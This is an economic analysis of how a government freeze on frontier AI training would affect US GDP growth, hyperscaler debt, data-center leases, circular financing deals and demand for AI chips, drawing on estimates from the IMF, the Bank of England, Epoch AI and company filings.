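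American companies bought computers long before ChatGPT and would have kept buying them without it. The estimates in the table attribute all growth in a category to AI. Another method projects the earlier trend forward and attributes to AI only spending above that trend.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, extends the 2015–2022 trend in computer spending as a share of GDP to the present and attributes any spending above that trend to AI. Hypothetically, if the trend implied 0.6% of GDP today and companies actually spent 1%, Epoch would attribute the extra 0.4% to AI. It then adds all data-center construction, which the Census Bureau reports separately, and its own estimate of spending on networking equipment. Epoch bases that estimate on the sales and market share of Arista, a maker of network switches, assumes the US accounts for 70% of the world market, and adds spending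 on one type of Nvidia switch.

There is decent evidence that the extra computer spending is on AI. Since mid-2023, it has moved closely with net imports of AI chips and with Nvidia's sales to American customers. The estimate could still be too high or too low. It is too low if companies have cut back on office computers to pay for AI, because total computer spending then rises by less than AI spending does. Soto and colleagues add that the trend becomes less reliable each year, as other changes in the economy move spending off its old path.

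The above-trend estimates look much smaller than Furman's 92%. Panday and Gruenwald estimate that GDP was about 0.5% larger in the second quarter of 2025 than if technology investment had followed its 2011 to 2022 trend. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* gives only 0.2% to 0.3% for the same quarter because it leaves out software, research and power construction.

The estimates differ partly because one is a level and the other is a growth rate. Panday and Gruenwald measured how much bigger the economy had become by mid-2025, after about two and a half years of boom. If the extra 0.5% built up evenly, it added about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. Furman measured the annualized contribution of a whole category of spending over six months. Both estimates can be correct, but only Panday and Gruenwald try to estimate what AI added beyond normal technology spending.

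### The third quarter of 2026

Growth then rose to an annualized 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The agency's first estimate for the third quarter was 3.4%. Brown attributes the upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by software and the AI buildout.

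Freedom Bunker breaks the 4.3% down as follows.

| Part of GDP | Contribution in points |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | +2.78 |
| Fixed investment | +2.10 |
| Inventories | +1.64 |
| Government | +0.97 |
| Exports minus imports | −3.21 |

Housing shrank, so business investment added slightly more than the 2.10 points shown. Freedom Bunker takes this as a sign that Slok's 65% is now too low. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), however, the economist Menzie Chinn compared investment in computers and software with imports of computers and chips and found them about equal. By that measure, the buildout's net contribution was close to zero in the fastest quarter of growth in almost three years.

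Neither reading is strong evidence on its own. Chinn's calculation leaves out data-center and power-plant construction, which is mostly American work. The large rise in inventories may include imported chips that companies had not yet installed, and Kommersant reports that buyers were hurrying to import some data-center supplies before a December tariff. If so, the third quarter looks worse than it was, and a later quarter will look better.

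Price changes also complicate the figures. Computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at a 13.1% annualized rate in the quarter, according to The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. Some of the extra money companies spent on servers therefore bought no extra computing. Freedom Bunker calculates that about a third of the revision to GDP came from lower estimated inflation rather than higher spending.

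Data-center investment has added between 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points to annual US growth over the past year or so, according to most estimates that subtract imports. Capital Economics's estimate is at the low end, about 0.3 points in both 2025 and 2026. IBTimes UK reports that Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics puts the contribution at 0.7 points, though it does not give the method.

### What the economy would have done without the boom

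A growth contribution measures where growth appeared, not how much the economy would have grown without AI, as Furman noted when publishing the 92% figure. Without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would have grown more. Furman guessed, very roughly, that this extra growth might have replaced about half of what AI added.

Some later evidence fits that guess. According to Knightley, business investment outside technology fell year over year for six straight quarters through the first quarter of 2026. Knightley thinks technology spending crowded it out. The National Memo describes businesses in several regions that cannot find construction workers because data centers have hired them. But tariffs and high interest rates would have hurt other investment even without AI, so crowding out can explain only part of the weakness.

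Furman has since greatly lowered the estimate. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) reports a simulation with the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, which indicates that the buildout alone has made GDP only about 0.3% larger. Adding the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. The model accounts for imports and for the higher interest rates that the boom has caused. IBTimes UK reports that Furman put the boom's contribution "to growth" at 0.6 to 0.7 points in the discussion three days later. This is probably the same result. If so, it describes the size of the economy after several years of boom and includes the stock market's effect, so its similarity to the Fed staff's 0.73 points does not mean the two estimates agree.

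If Furman's guess about the other industries is right, they would also make up some of the lost growth after a freeze, though this would take time. An electrician can move from a data center to a hospital project within weeks, but the project needs plans, permits and a loan before construction can start.

### What happens when the spending stops growing, or falls

If one category of investment in a $30 trillion economy rises from $900 billion to $1.2 trillion in a year, reaching 4% of GDP, the extra $300 billion adds one percentage point to growth. If spending stays at $1.2 trillion the next year, it adds nothing to growth. If companies then cut spending by 30% the year after, the $360 billion drop takes 1.2 percentage points off growth.

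Imports shrink all of these numbers, because when companies cancel an order for foreign servers, imports fall too. For simplicity, the table keeps GDP at $30 trillion throughout.

| Change in spending over the year | Contribution before removing imports | If half is imported | If 75% is imported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by a third | +1.0 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| Stays flat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls 30% | −1.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
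| Stays at the lower level | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If imports are ignored, growth swings by 2.2 points between the boom year and the year of the cut. With 75% import content, it swings by 0.55 points. The true figure for a category this broad probably lies between the two right-hand columns, because Furman's 75% applies to data centers and most of the 4% is software, much of it written in the United States. Capital Economics estimates that a 10% fall in AI spending would take around 0.1 points off growth, so a 30% fall would take off around 0.3 points, the same as in the last column. Foreign suppliers would bear most of the lost sales.

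In the last row, growth is back to normal only because spending has stopped falling. The economy remains smaller than it would have been, by the amount the cut removed, until other spending replaces it.

The comparison also depends on when a freeze begins. If hyperscaler spending levels off at 3% of GDP from 2027, as in the forecasts in Slok's note, it will grow no faster than the economy and its contribution to growth will fade even without a freeze. Freedom Bunker reports that Goldman Sachs' chief economist, Jan Hatzius, also expects the boost from AI investment to weaken through 2027. A freeze in 2028 that only stopped spending from rising would then reduce growth only slightly. Most of the loss would come from spending cuts, whose size would depend on how much of the spending goes to frontier training.

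The effect on GDP also depends on what companies cut. Suppose 90% of the money spent on servers goes abroad, but only 10% of the money spent on construction. Canceling $100 billion of servers would lower GDP by $10 billion, while canceling $100 billion of construction would lower it by $90 billion. A research halt that led companies to order fewer chips would therefore reduce GDP less per dollar cut than a construction halt. But a data center without servers earns nothing, so companies rarely cut one for long without cutting the other.

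### Training and AI services in the accounts

A freeze would also remove some output unrelated to new buildings. Carpinelli and colleagues explain that when an AI lab rents computing power from Amazon to train a model, the expense counts as research and development, which the national accounts treat as investment. A freeze would eliminate that investment directly, even if every data center stayed open.

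The lab or its cloud provider could sell the computing power to customers instead, but the effect on GDP would depend on the buyer. A household's ChatGPT subscription counts as consumption, and a foreign company's use of an American data center counts as an export. An American carmaker's subscription is an intermediate input, like the flour in a loaf of bread, and it raises GDP only if the carmaker produces more or better cars as a result. If chips moved from training models to serving American businesses, measured GDP could therefore fall at first even though the chips were used just as much.

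If data-center construction slowed, sales of AI services could still offset much of the loss to GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of 72 advanced Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at published prices. Running costs are about $0.2 million. At those prices, a fully rented rack pays for itself within about a year, and a year's sales from new data centers could add as much to GDP as building them did.

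That calculation assumes that customers pay list prices for every hour and that most of them are final users. The second assumption looks doubtful, at least for households, because bank data that Knightley cites show that only 2% to 3% of them pay for AI tools, typically $20 to $30 a month. The first assumption might not hold in a freeze, because labs that stopped training would put their spare computing power on the market all at once, and rental prices would probably fall.

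## Who has lent to the AI buildout and what has been promised

Falling rental prices would do the most damage where someone had borrowed to buy the chips. Until recently, borrowing was a small part of the buildout. In October 2025, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), argued that a fall in AI shares need not spread to the financial system because owners, not lenders, had supplied most of the money, according to Realtid's *IMF*. A year later, the IMF listed AI debt among the things that could make a crash worse.

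### From cash flow to borrowing

Operating cash flow is the money a business brings in after paying its running costs and before buying long-lived assets. In the first nine months of 2026, the five hyperscalers had a record $542.9 billion of it and spent $556.9 billion on capital projects (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*). Their capital spending had never exceeded their operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. Their free cash flow, what remains after capital spending, went from a surplus of $143.5 billion to a deficit of $14 billion in a year.

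A $14 billion deficit is small for companies of this size, but some have much larger deficits than others. Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in the third quarter, while it spent $75.9 billion on capital projects and raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt. Alphabet raised about $29 billion from debt and $12.4 billion by selling shares. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta's free cash flow has also turned negative, and that its shares fell after it reported otherwise strong earnings in October.

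The five companies also have less left to cut in a bad year. Stopping share buybacks is one of the easiest ways to save money because it breaks no contract, but they had already cut buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft still expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). They had spent a little over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves more than $200 billion for the last quarter.

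Lenders have supplied a growing share of the money. Companies around the world had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt by early September, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to The Tribune's *Bank of England says AI investment boom raises financial risks*. JPMorgan analysts expect AI companies to borrow around $4.1 trillion between 2026 and 2030. Forecasts were much lower in December 2025, when the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) cited estimates of just over $5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending over five years, about half of it from outside finance.

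The hyperscalers now account for 10% of the world's new investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1% in 2024, according to the IMF. World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* reports that the Bank of England expects them to issue more than $305 billion of bonds this year and puts their share at about 8%. The two shares may differ because the institutions are counting different months or companies. The Bank also thinks that borrowing on this scale could push up interest rates for governments, households and other businesses. A freeze that reduced the borrowing would ease that pressure, though it would help other borrowers in few other ways.

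### Who loses on each kind of debt

The total says little about who would lose money in a freeze, because lenders have very different claims.

An investment-grade bond is a tradable loan to a company that rating agencies consider unlikely to default. Someone who buys an Alphabet bond has a claim on all of Alphabet, including its search advertising business. If one of Alphabet's data centers stands empty, its shareholders lose money, but its bondholders still receive their interest. Bondholders would take a loss only if Alphabet failed or if they had to sell the bond early for less than they paid.

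Companies with weaker credit ratings issue high-yield bonds, which pay more interest. A small cloud company that does little except rent out chips has no other major source of income, such as a search engine, to cover its debts. Losing one big customer could leave it unable to pay its bondholders, who would then share whatever its assets sold for.

Private credit funds lend directly to companies, using money from investors such as insurers and pension funds. Morgan Stanley analysts expect them to finance around $700 billion of data-center spending between 2026 and 2028, The Tribune reports. The funds' investors bear any losses and may learn of them late, because the loans rarely trade and so have no market price to show that they have lost value. Some funds have already become choosier about data centers, according to Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market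 risks* (2026).

The borrower is often a separate company that exists only to own one data center. Investor.bg's *Oracle оглавява вълната от наеми на центрове за данни* reports that Meta rents its flagship AI site in Louisiana from such a company, which is borrowing tens of billions of dollars to build it. Meta does not owe that debt directly. If the rent stopped, the lenders could take the building, but they could pursue Meta only for what it had promised in the lease or in a guarantee. World Journal reports that hyperscalers commonly back these companies with leases, purchase agreements and guarantees, so the hyperscalers would bear some of the loss.

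A lease puts the loss on the tenant for as long as the tenant can pay. The five hyperscalers had signed leases worth about $1.09 trillion that had not yet begun by early August, nearly four times the lease debt on their balance sheets, according to CNA's *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*. Accounting rules generally keep a lease off the balance sheet until the building is ready to use. (The $1.09 trillion is a sum of payments over many years, so it overstates the burden compared with ordinary debt, which counts future payments at their lower present value.)

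Some lenders take chips as security. The Week's *Supersized* reports that Lambda, a cloud company, bought Nvidia chips with money borrowed against them, and that Nvidia then agreed to pay $1.3 billion over four years to rent them back. If Lambda stopped paying its lenders, they could seize the chips and sell them. That protects a lender well when one borrower fails and other companies still want chips. After a freeze, many lenders might try to sell similar chips at once, although the price would depend on how much computing the freeze left idle.

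### Circular deals

Nvidia was both Lambda's supplier and its customer. The IMF looked at 14 similar deals in its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report*. In a typical one, a cloud company might pay $10 billion for shares in an AI lab, and the lab might promise to rent $40 billion of computing from it over several years. The cloud company can then show lenders that promise when it borrows to build the data centers.

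Fourteen deals made since 2023 involved about $300 billion of equity, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue*. Most of the equity came from hyperscalers and went to financially weaker AI companies. About $320 billion of the debt was tied to those weaker companies, including debt that the investors had guaranteed.

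The IMF worries most about what bankers call wrong-way risk, in which a lender's or investor's losses all come at once. If the lab in the example failed, the cloud company would lose its $10 billion stake and most of the $40 billion in future rent, but would still have to repay the money it borrowed for the data centers. The IMF also found that only a handful of companies made the promises.

This would be worse in a freeze than in the failure of a single lab. When one lab fails, its rivals can take over its customers and perhaps its computing capacity. A freeze would stop frontier training at every lab on the same day, so no lab would need more chips for that training.

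The deals are still small compared with the world economy, and in April 2026 the IMF judged their effect on financial stability to be modest. Realtid's *IMF-chefen varnar* reports that in November the IMF's head, Kristalina Georgieva, put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it borrowed, and was more worried about its rapid growth than its size. That total appears to be the combined equity and debt of the 14 deals, plus some growth. Nvidia has promised to support several of its own customers, and Tim Arcuri, a UBS analyst, estimates that at least $50 billion would disappear from the system if Nvidia withdrew.

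The Bank of England gave a similar warning in its half-yearly stability report on November 26. It called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said this made trouble in one area more likely to spread, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank estimates that the hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion. In October, the investment analyst Bret Jensen reached a similar total, with over $1.3 trillion of debt and roughly $3 trillion off the balance sheet, according to Common Dreams' *IMF Warns of Debt-Fueled AI Spending*.

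### What companies have promised to buy

Most of the $4 trillion therefore consists of promises to pay for things suppliers have yet to deliver. UDN's *四大CSP支出衝2.4兆美元* reports that Bloomberg counted almost $2.4 trillion of these commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Al Bayan's *شركات كبرى تتعهد بـ 3 تريليونات دولار للذكاء الاصطناعي* gives a newer count, from late October, of more than $3 trillion with Oracle included. About $1.3 trillion of that is future leases and $1.9 trillion is other purchases. Alphabet's commitments have grown roughly eightfold in a year.

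Each company counts differently, so the totals are less exact than they look. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) compares the filings for the end of September.

| Company | Purchase commitments | Leases not yet begun | Amount counted when price or volume can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $924 billion | $131 billion | The maximum |
| Meta | $455 billion | $356 billion | The minimum |
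| Amazon | $254 billion | $165 billion | The minimum |

Alphabet may therefore end up paying less than the table shows, and Meta and Amazon may pay more. Alphabet's total also includes about $122 billion, mainly in open purchase orders, while Amazon's excludes orders it can generally cancel. The table also includes some spending that isn't for AI, such as Meta's on consumer headsets and Alphabet's and Amazon's on content licenses.

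In a freeze, the due dates would matter as much as the totals. Alphabet has to pay $213 billion within 12 months, more than the $195 billion to $205 billion it plans for capital spending in all of 2026. Meta owes $121 billion in 2027, compared with a 2026 capital budget of $135 billion to $145 billion. The comparison is rough because the contracts include some energy and rented computing that would not count as capital spending, but it suggests that Alphabet and Meta could not cut their spending by much in the first year of a freeze. That would limit the damage to GDP at first, but the companies would be paying for equipment they might no longer need. Amazon has more room to cut, because it has committed only $64 billion to property and equipment for 2027, under a third of this year's budget.

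The AI labs have promised far more relative to their income. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in its securities filing of November 2, 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. That revenue was up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and the company expects it to grow enough to cover the commitments. If a freeze held revenue near today's level, Anthropic could not pay for all of them.

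Adding Anthropic's $895 billion to the hyperscalers' $3 trillion would count some computing twice, because when a lab promises to rent computing from a cloud company and the cloud company orders chips to supply it, both promises cover the same machines. If the lab cancels, the cloud company still has to pay for the chips, so one lab's trouble would spread to its suppliers. Jensen estimates that about half of the hyperscalers' new infrastructure is for OpenAI and Anthropic.

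### Investors who borrowed to buy AI shares

Many of the companies' shareholders have also borrowed, which can make a fall in share prices steeper.

Suppose a hedge fund (a lightly regulated fund for wealthy investors and institutions) has $100 million of its own and borrows $200 million to hold $300 million of AI shares. If the shares fall 20%, to $240 million, the fund still owes $200 million, so only $40 million of its own money remains. If its lender allows no more than $2 of debt for each $1 of the fund's own money, the fund can now hold only $120 million of shares and has to sell half of what it owns into a falling market. The lender's demand for more cash or collateral, which forces the sale, is called a margin call.

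This happened in July 2026 to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund with large, concentrated bets on AI. Its losses on borrowed positions led to margin calls that forced it to sell, according to Realtid, which reports that the IMF used the fund as an example of the danger. AI and chip shares fell sharply that month. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee found that forced selling by investors with borrowed money had amplified the fall, but that markets had remained orderly, The Tribune reports.

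Something similar happened in November, when the companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion in value in a week before recovering part of it. World Journal reports that the Bank again blamed some of the volatility on hedge funds reducing their debts. The Bank again saw little effect on other markets but warned that a bigger shock could force funds to sell government bonds as well.

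Investors are using much more borrowed money to buy shares than they did in 2024. Hedge funds' equity positions and loans for buying shares have grown from 10% to about 15% of advanced economies' GDP since then, according to IMF figures in Financial Express. Small investors have joined in through leveraged exchange-traded funds, which use borrowing or derivatives to multiply the daily gains and losses of the shares they track. The proportion of these funds' holdings in single stocks rose from 16% to 28%. These funds have to sell after every fall to keep the multiple constant.

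July and November don't show how markets would respond to a freeze, because investors in both months could hope that prices would recover once the mood improved. After a binding order to stop training, investors would have less reason to buy, and lenders might demand more collateral from all their clients at the same time.

### How one data center could fail

The losses are easier to follow in an invented example. A developer sets up a company to build a $10 billion data center full of chips. The developer puts in $2 billion, and private credit funds lend the other $8 billion. In the first year, the company must pay $640 million in interest (8%) and repay $1 billion of the loan, a total of $1.64 billion. An AI lab rents the whole site for training at $2 billion a year.

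The lab earns $6 billion a year from customers and spends $10 billion: $6 billion on serving those customers, $2 billion on the rent, and $2 billion on other training expenses. Investors cover the $4 billion gap by buying new shares because they expect the next model to be far more profitable.

Then a freeze begins. The investors stop buying shares because there is no next model to fund. The lab cancels its other training expenses and saves $2 billion, but its customers' fees only just cover the cost of serving them. It has no money left for the rent, so it stops paying it.

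The developer's company looks for new tenants, but other labs are giving up space too, and the best offer is $1 billion a year. That covers the interest but only about a third of the loan repayment. Because the chips lose value each year, the lenders take over the data center and sell it rather than wait. The original price was five times the yearly rent. At the same multiple, the site now sells for $5 billion, so the developer loses its entire $2 billion and the lenders lose $3 billion.

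The result changes if a hyperscaler stands between the lab and the lenders.

| Arrangement | Developer loses | Lenders lose | Hyperscaler loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab rents directly | $2 billion | $3 billion | Nothing |
| A hyperscaler guarantees the loan | $2 billion | Nothing | $3 billion |
| A hyperscaler rents the site and resells the computing to the lab | Nothing | Nothing | $1 billion a year |

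In the last row, the hyperscaler pays $2 billion a year in rent and collects $1 billion a year from new customers for the five years left on its lease. It loses $5 billion, the same total as in the other rows. If it also owned shares in the lab, it would lose money on those too.

Oracle comes closest to this arrangement. By August it had signed $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, generally running 15 to 19 years. It has warned that the leases may not match its customers' contracts, so it could be left paying rent for computing that no customer is using, CNA reports. OpenAI, one of its customers, has agreed to pay it $30 billion a year, according to Investor.bg.

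Losses like these would also make lenders warier of other data centers. In November, the Bank of England warned, "Stress at individual firms can affect financing conditions for similar projects."

The example makes pessimistic assumptions about the lab. A real lab might raise its prices, or become profitable once it stops paying for training. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was only $567 million, and it raised around $100 billion when it listed in November. It could pay its bills for some time without new investors, but not if they came to $895 billion. OpenAI, which was still trying to raise money this autumn, looks more exposed.

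### Whether the hyperscalers could absorb the loss

There is a good case that the damage would not spread beyond the hyperscalers. Liz Hoffman of Semafor argued in October 2025 that past builders of railroads and telecom networks hurt their lenders when they failed, but that today's tech giants are financially healthy enough to pay for what they order, according to The Week. The IMF agrees that hyperscalers "have strong earnings from their core businesses" and that the investors in circular deals are generally sound, Common Dreams reports.

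A rough calculation supports this. At the pace of the first nine months, the five companies generate about $724 billion a year in operating cash flow. Suppose a freeze made a third of their $3.2 trillion in commitments worthless, and they still had to pay for that third over ten years. They would waste about $107 billion a year, or 15% of their operating cash flow. Shareholders would suffer, but most of the companies could keep paying their lenders. They would also save whatever they had planned to spend on data centers but had not yet committed.

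The argument is weaker now than when Hoffman made it, because the companies' free cash flow was still positive then. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned in June that competition might be leading all the companies to overcommit at once, according to Fortune (2026). The average also hides the position of Oracle, the weakest of them. Its borrowings in May were about 4.4 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, or 5.7 times including its existing leases, CNA reports. Jensen thinks bond prices already imply a substantial chance that Oracle will default within five years. Oracle expects its free cash flow to turn positive in 2028, but that presumably depends on its customers continuing to pay.

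Banks look fairly safe. The IMF tested them against a fall in AI shares combined with a jump in interest rates. In the test, their main capital ratio, which measures their capacity to absorb losses before depositors are at risk, fell by about 1.5 percentage points to around 11.5%, according to Realtid. But banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended the test with weak capital, up from 18% in 2025, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Even so, the Bank of England proposed lower capital requirements for some British lenders on the same day as its AI warning, according to Milliken and Seers' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

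The worst losses would more likely fall on labs, smaller cloud companies, the private funds that lend to them, and perhaps Oracle. How far those losses spread would depend on how many of the loans hyperscalers have guaranteed, and outsiders can't see most of those guarantees.

### Whether a government order would excuse the payments

All of this assumes that companies would still have to pay after a freeze. US contract law sometimes releases a party when a government order makes it impracticable to do what it promised, and many contracts contain a force majeure clause, which lists events that suspend the parties' duties. But a ban on training would not prevent companies from paying rent, and many of these clauses exclude payments.

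A tenant could argue instead that the order had destroyed the whole purpose of the lease. Courts rarely accept this if the property still has a use. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* (1944), a tenant had leased a site to sell new cars, and the federal government then restricted those sales because of the war. The tenant moved out and stopped paying rent. The California Supreme Court ruled for the landlord, partly because some sales were still allowed and the landlord had offered to permit other uses of the site. A data center that can no longer train frontier models can still run existing ones, so a lab would probably lose the same argument under a training cap. It would have a stronger case if inspectors had switched off the chips.

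A construction halt would have a different effect, because suppliers could not deliver. Sean explains that Alphabet's commitments depend on the other party delivering what it promised. If a developer could not legally finish a data center, Alphabet would probably owe no rent on it, and the developer and its lenders would be left with a half-built site.

The wording of each contract will often matter more than these general rules. Investor.bg reports that some leases let the tenant withdraw under certain conditions. Alphabet's energy contracts generally require it to pay a minimum amount whether or not it uses the power, and to pay substantial fees if it ends them early. Meta has up to $14.7 billion of cloud commitments that shrink if the provider sells the computing capacity to someone else.

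Congress could also write relief into the law that imposed the freeze, but this would shift the losses to others. If a hyperscaler no longer had to pay for a data center, the developer and its lenders would lose that income, and most of them have far less cash than the hyperscaler. A law that released hyperscalers from their contracts could therefore cause more defaults than one that made them pay in full.

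## How much AI spending depends on frontier training

Contracts determine who pays for the computing that companies have already ordered. How much they would order after a freeze depends on the share of AI spending that requires new frontier training runs, or training dependence. A freeze would barely affect chipmakers if that share is 5%, but if it is 50%, they could lose half of their AI sales unless other customers stepped in. No company reports the figure, but prospectuses, leaked accounts and estimates of chip use narrow the range considerably.

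### How labs divide their computing

A final training run produces the model a lab releases, but most of the work comes before it. Researchers train small trial versions, generate artificial training data, test ideas that often fail, and build models the lab never releases. This earlier work and the final runs together make up research and development (R&D) computing. Most of the lab's other computing is inference, which means running trained models for users.

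Final training runs account for a small part of what AI labs spend on R&D computing. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D computing in 2024 and that 9.6% of this went to final runs. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese labs that disclosed their R&D computing when they listed in Hong Kong.

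Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a final run by dividing the number of operations it took by the number a chip performs in an hour, then multiplying by an hourly rent of $1.50 to $3. The main uncertainty is the chip's real speed, which they assume is usually 15% to 35% of its rated speed. MiniMax's higher share is due in large part to its video models, and drops to about 12% without them. These are shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of operations, because experiments leave chips waiting between jobs more often.

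The division between R&D and inference matters more for a research halt, and here the evidence is better.

| Lab and period | R&D computing | Inference | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 (Microsoft only) | $10.6 billion | $6 billion | 64% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | At most $3 billion | At least 66% |

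The inference figure for 2024 comes from press reports that Epoch AI collected. For 2025, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) draws on OpenAI's audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. Digitec's *Leaked figures show* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for training new models and $6 billion for answering users' prompts. Those figures exclude payments to other suppliers. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 split between training and inference at roughly even.

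OpenAI's total R&D bill was much larger, at $19.2 billion, according to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. The $8.6 billion that didn't go to Microsoft presumably covers researchers' pay as well as other computing. Treating all R&D spending as chip demand would therefore overstate how much hardware a freeze would idle.

Anthropic's figures for 2026 are the best available because they come from its S-1, the prospectus a company files with the SEC before selling shares to the public. Epoch AI's 2025 figures rest on press reports. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that, of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half of 2026, at most 27% went to serving paying customers and about 7% to free users. The remaining 66% or more went to training, research and the company's own use of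 Claude. The company's own use is technically inference, but much of it probably helps researchers build the next model and would also shrink under a research halt.

The R&D share of Anthropic's computing rose even as the company found more customers. Paying customers used up to 44% of its computing in the first half of 2025 and 27% a year later, when revenue was 14 times as high. Serving them had come to cost much less per dollar of sales, and Anthropic put most of the growth in its computing into research.

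The leading labs seem to use between half and two-thirds of their computing for R&D. The calculations below use 60%, with final training runs taking 15% of the R&D share.

### From the labs to the whole industry

Many AI chips are used outside the frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the five labs with the most computing together probably used less than half. The rest runs smaller labs' models, generates images, or selects posts and advertisements on Instagram. The estimates for Google and Meta are the least certain because they share their chips between frontier research and older businesses.

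If the five labs have 40% of the world's installed AI computing capacity and use 60% of that for R&D, then frontier R&D takes 24% of all installed capacity and final training runs take less than 4%.

A larger share of spending on new chips depends on training, because the labs are growing faster than everyone else. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing in 2025 while the world total tripled, and it planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Jensen estimates that half of the hyperscalers' new infrastructure is for OpenAI and Anthropic. If Google's and Meta's own labs raise that share to 60%, and 60% of it goes to R&D, then 36% of new AI spending depends on frontier R&D.

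### What idle chips could do instead

Most of these chips can switch from research to serving customers within hours. Anthropic already does this every day on some of its Amazon chips, training in the evening and pausing during the day when customers need the capacity, according to *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025). In its S-1, Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads".

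Some of the money would still be wasted. A big training run needs fast networking to connect its chips, and inference needs far less of it. Labs also pay for researchers' salaries and training data, which have no use in inference.

If Anthropic responded to a freeze by moving all the computing it uses for research and internal work to paying customers, it could serve about 3.4 times as many of them. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and at that pace it would need a little over nine months to fill the added capacity.

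The shock is milder for the world as a whole. If frontier R&D occupies 25 of every 100 chips, a research halt would raise the number available for everything else from 75 to 100, or by a third. If customers' total spending stayed the same, the price of an hour on a chip would fall by 25%. According to Epoch AI, tight supply had raised that price by about 30% in 2026 as of May, so the halt would roughly cancel the increase.

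How long prices stayed low would depend on how fast demand for existing models kept growing. The table assumes that nobody installs any more chips.

| Yearly growth in demand for other uses | Time to fill the freed chips |
|---|---|
| Triples | 3 months |
| Doubles | 5 months |
| 30% | 13 months |
| 10% | 3 years |

In practice, chips that companies had already ordered would keep arriving, which would deepen the glut and make it last longer.

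Lower prices would also encourage people to use AI more. At the software company Vercel, AI use measured in tokens (the fragments of text that models process) rose 59% in its July figures while spending on them rose 37%, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The average price per token must have fallen by about 14%. Demand would have to be extremely sensitive to price for that drop alone to explain the extra use. AI use was rising quickly anyway, so we can't tell from Vercel's figures how much of the increase lower prices caused.

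Some evidence also points to resistance among buyers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that Bain, a consulting firm, surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' worries about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. Cheaper computing would ease those worries, but a company that gets nothing useful from AI won't buy three times as much just because the price fell.

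### Two opposite forecasts

Joel Brookhart forecast in the Los Angeles Times that a pause would cause no material slowdown, and the strongest evidence for this is the shortage of computing power. Anthropic wrote in its amended S-1 that "customer demand exceeds available compute", according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5 billion on short-term computing contracts in the third quarter, about half of its computing bill, even though prices were much higher than under its multi-year deals.

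But the shortage is partly Anthropic's own choice. In the first half of the year it turned customers away, or made them wait, while using about two-thirds of its computing for research and internal work. A research halt would free that computing immediately, which might end the shortage. Unmet demand shows that labs could find buyers for some of their idle chips, but not that they would need to order more.

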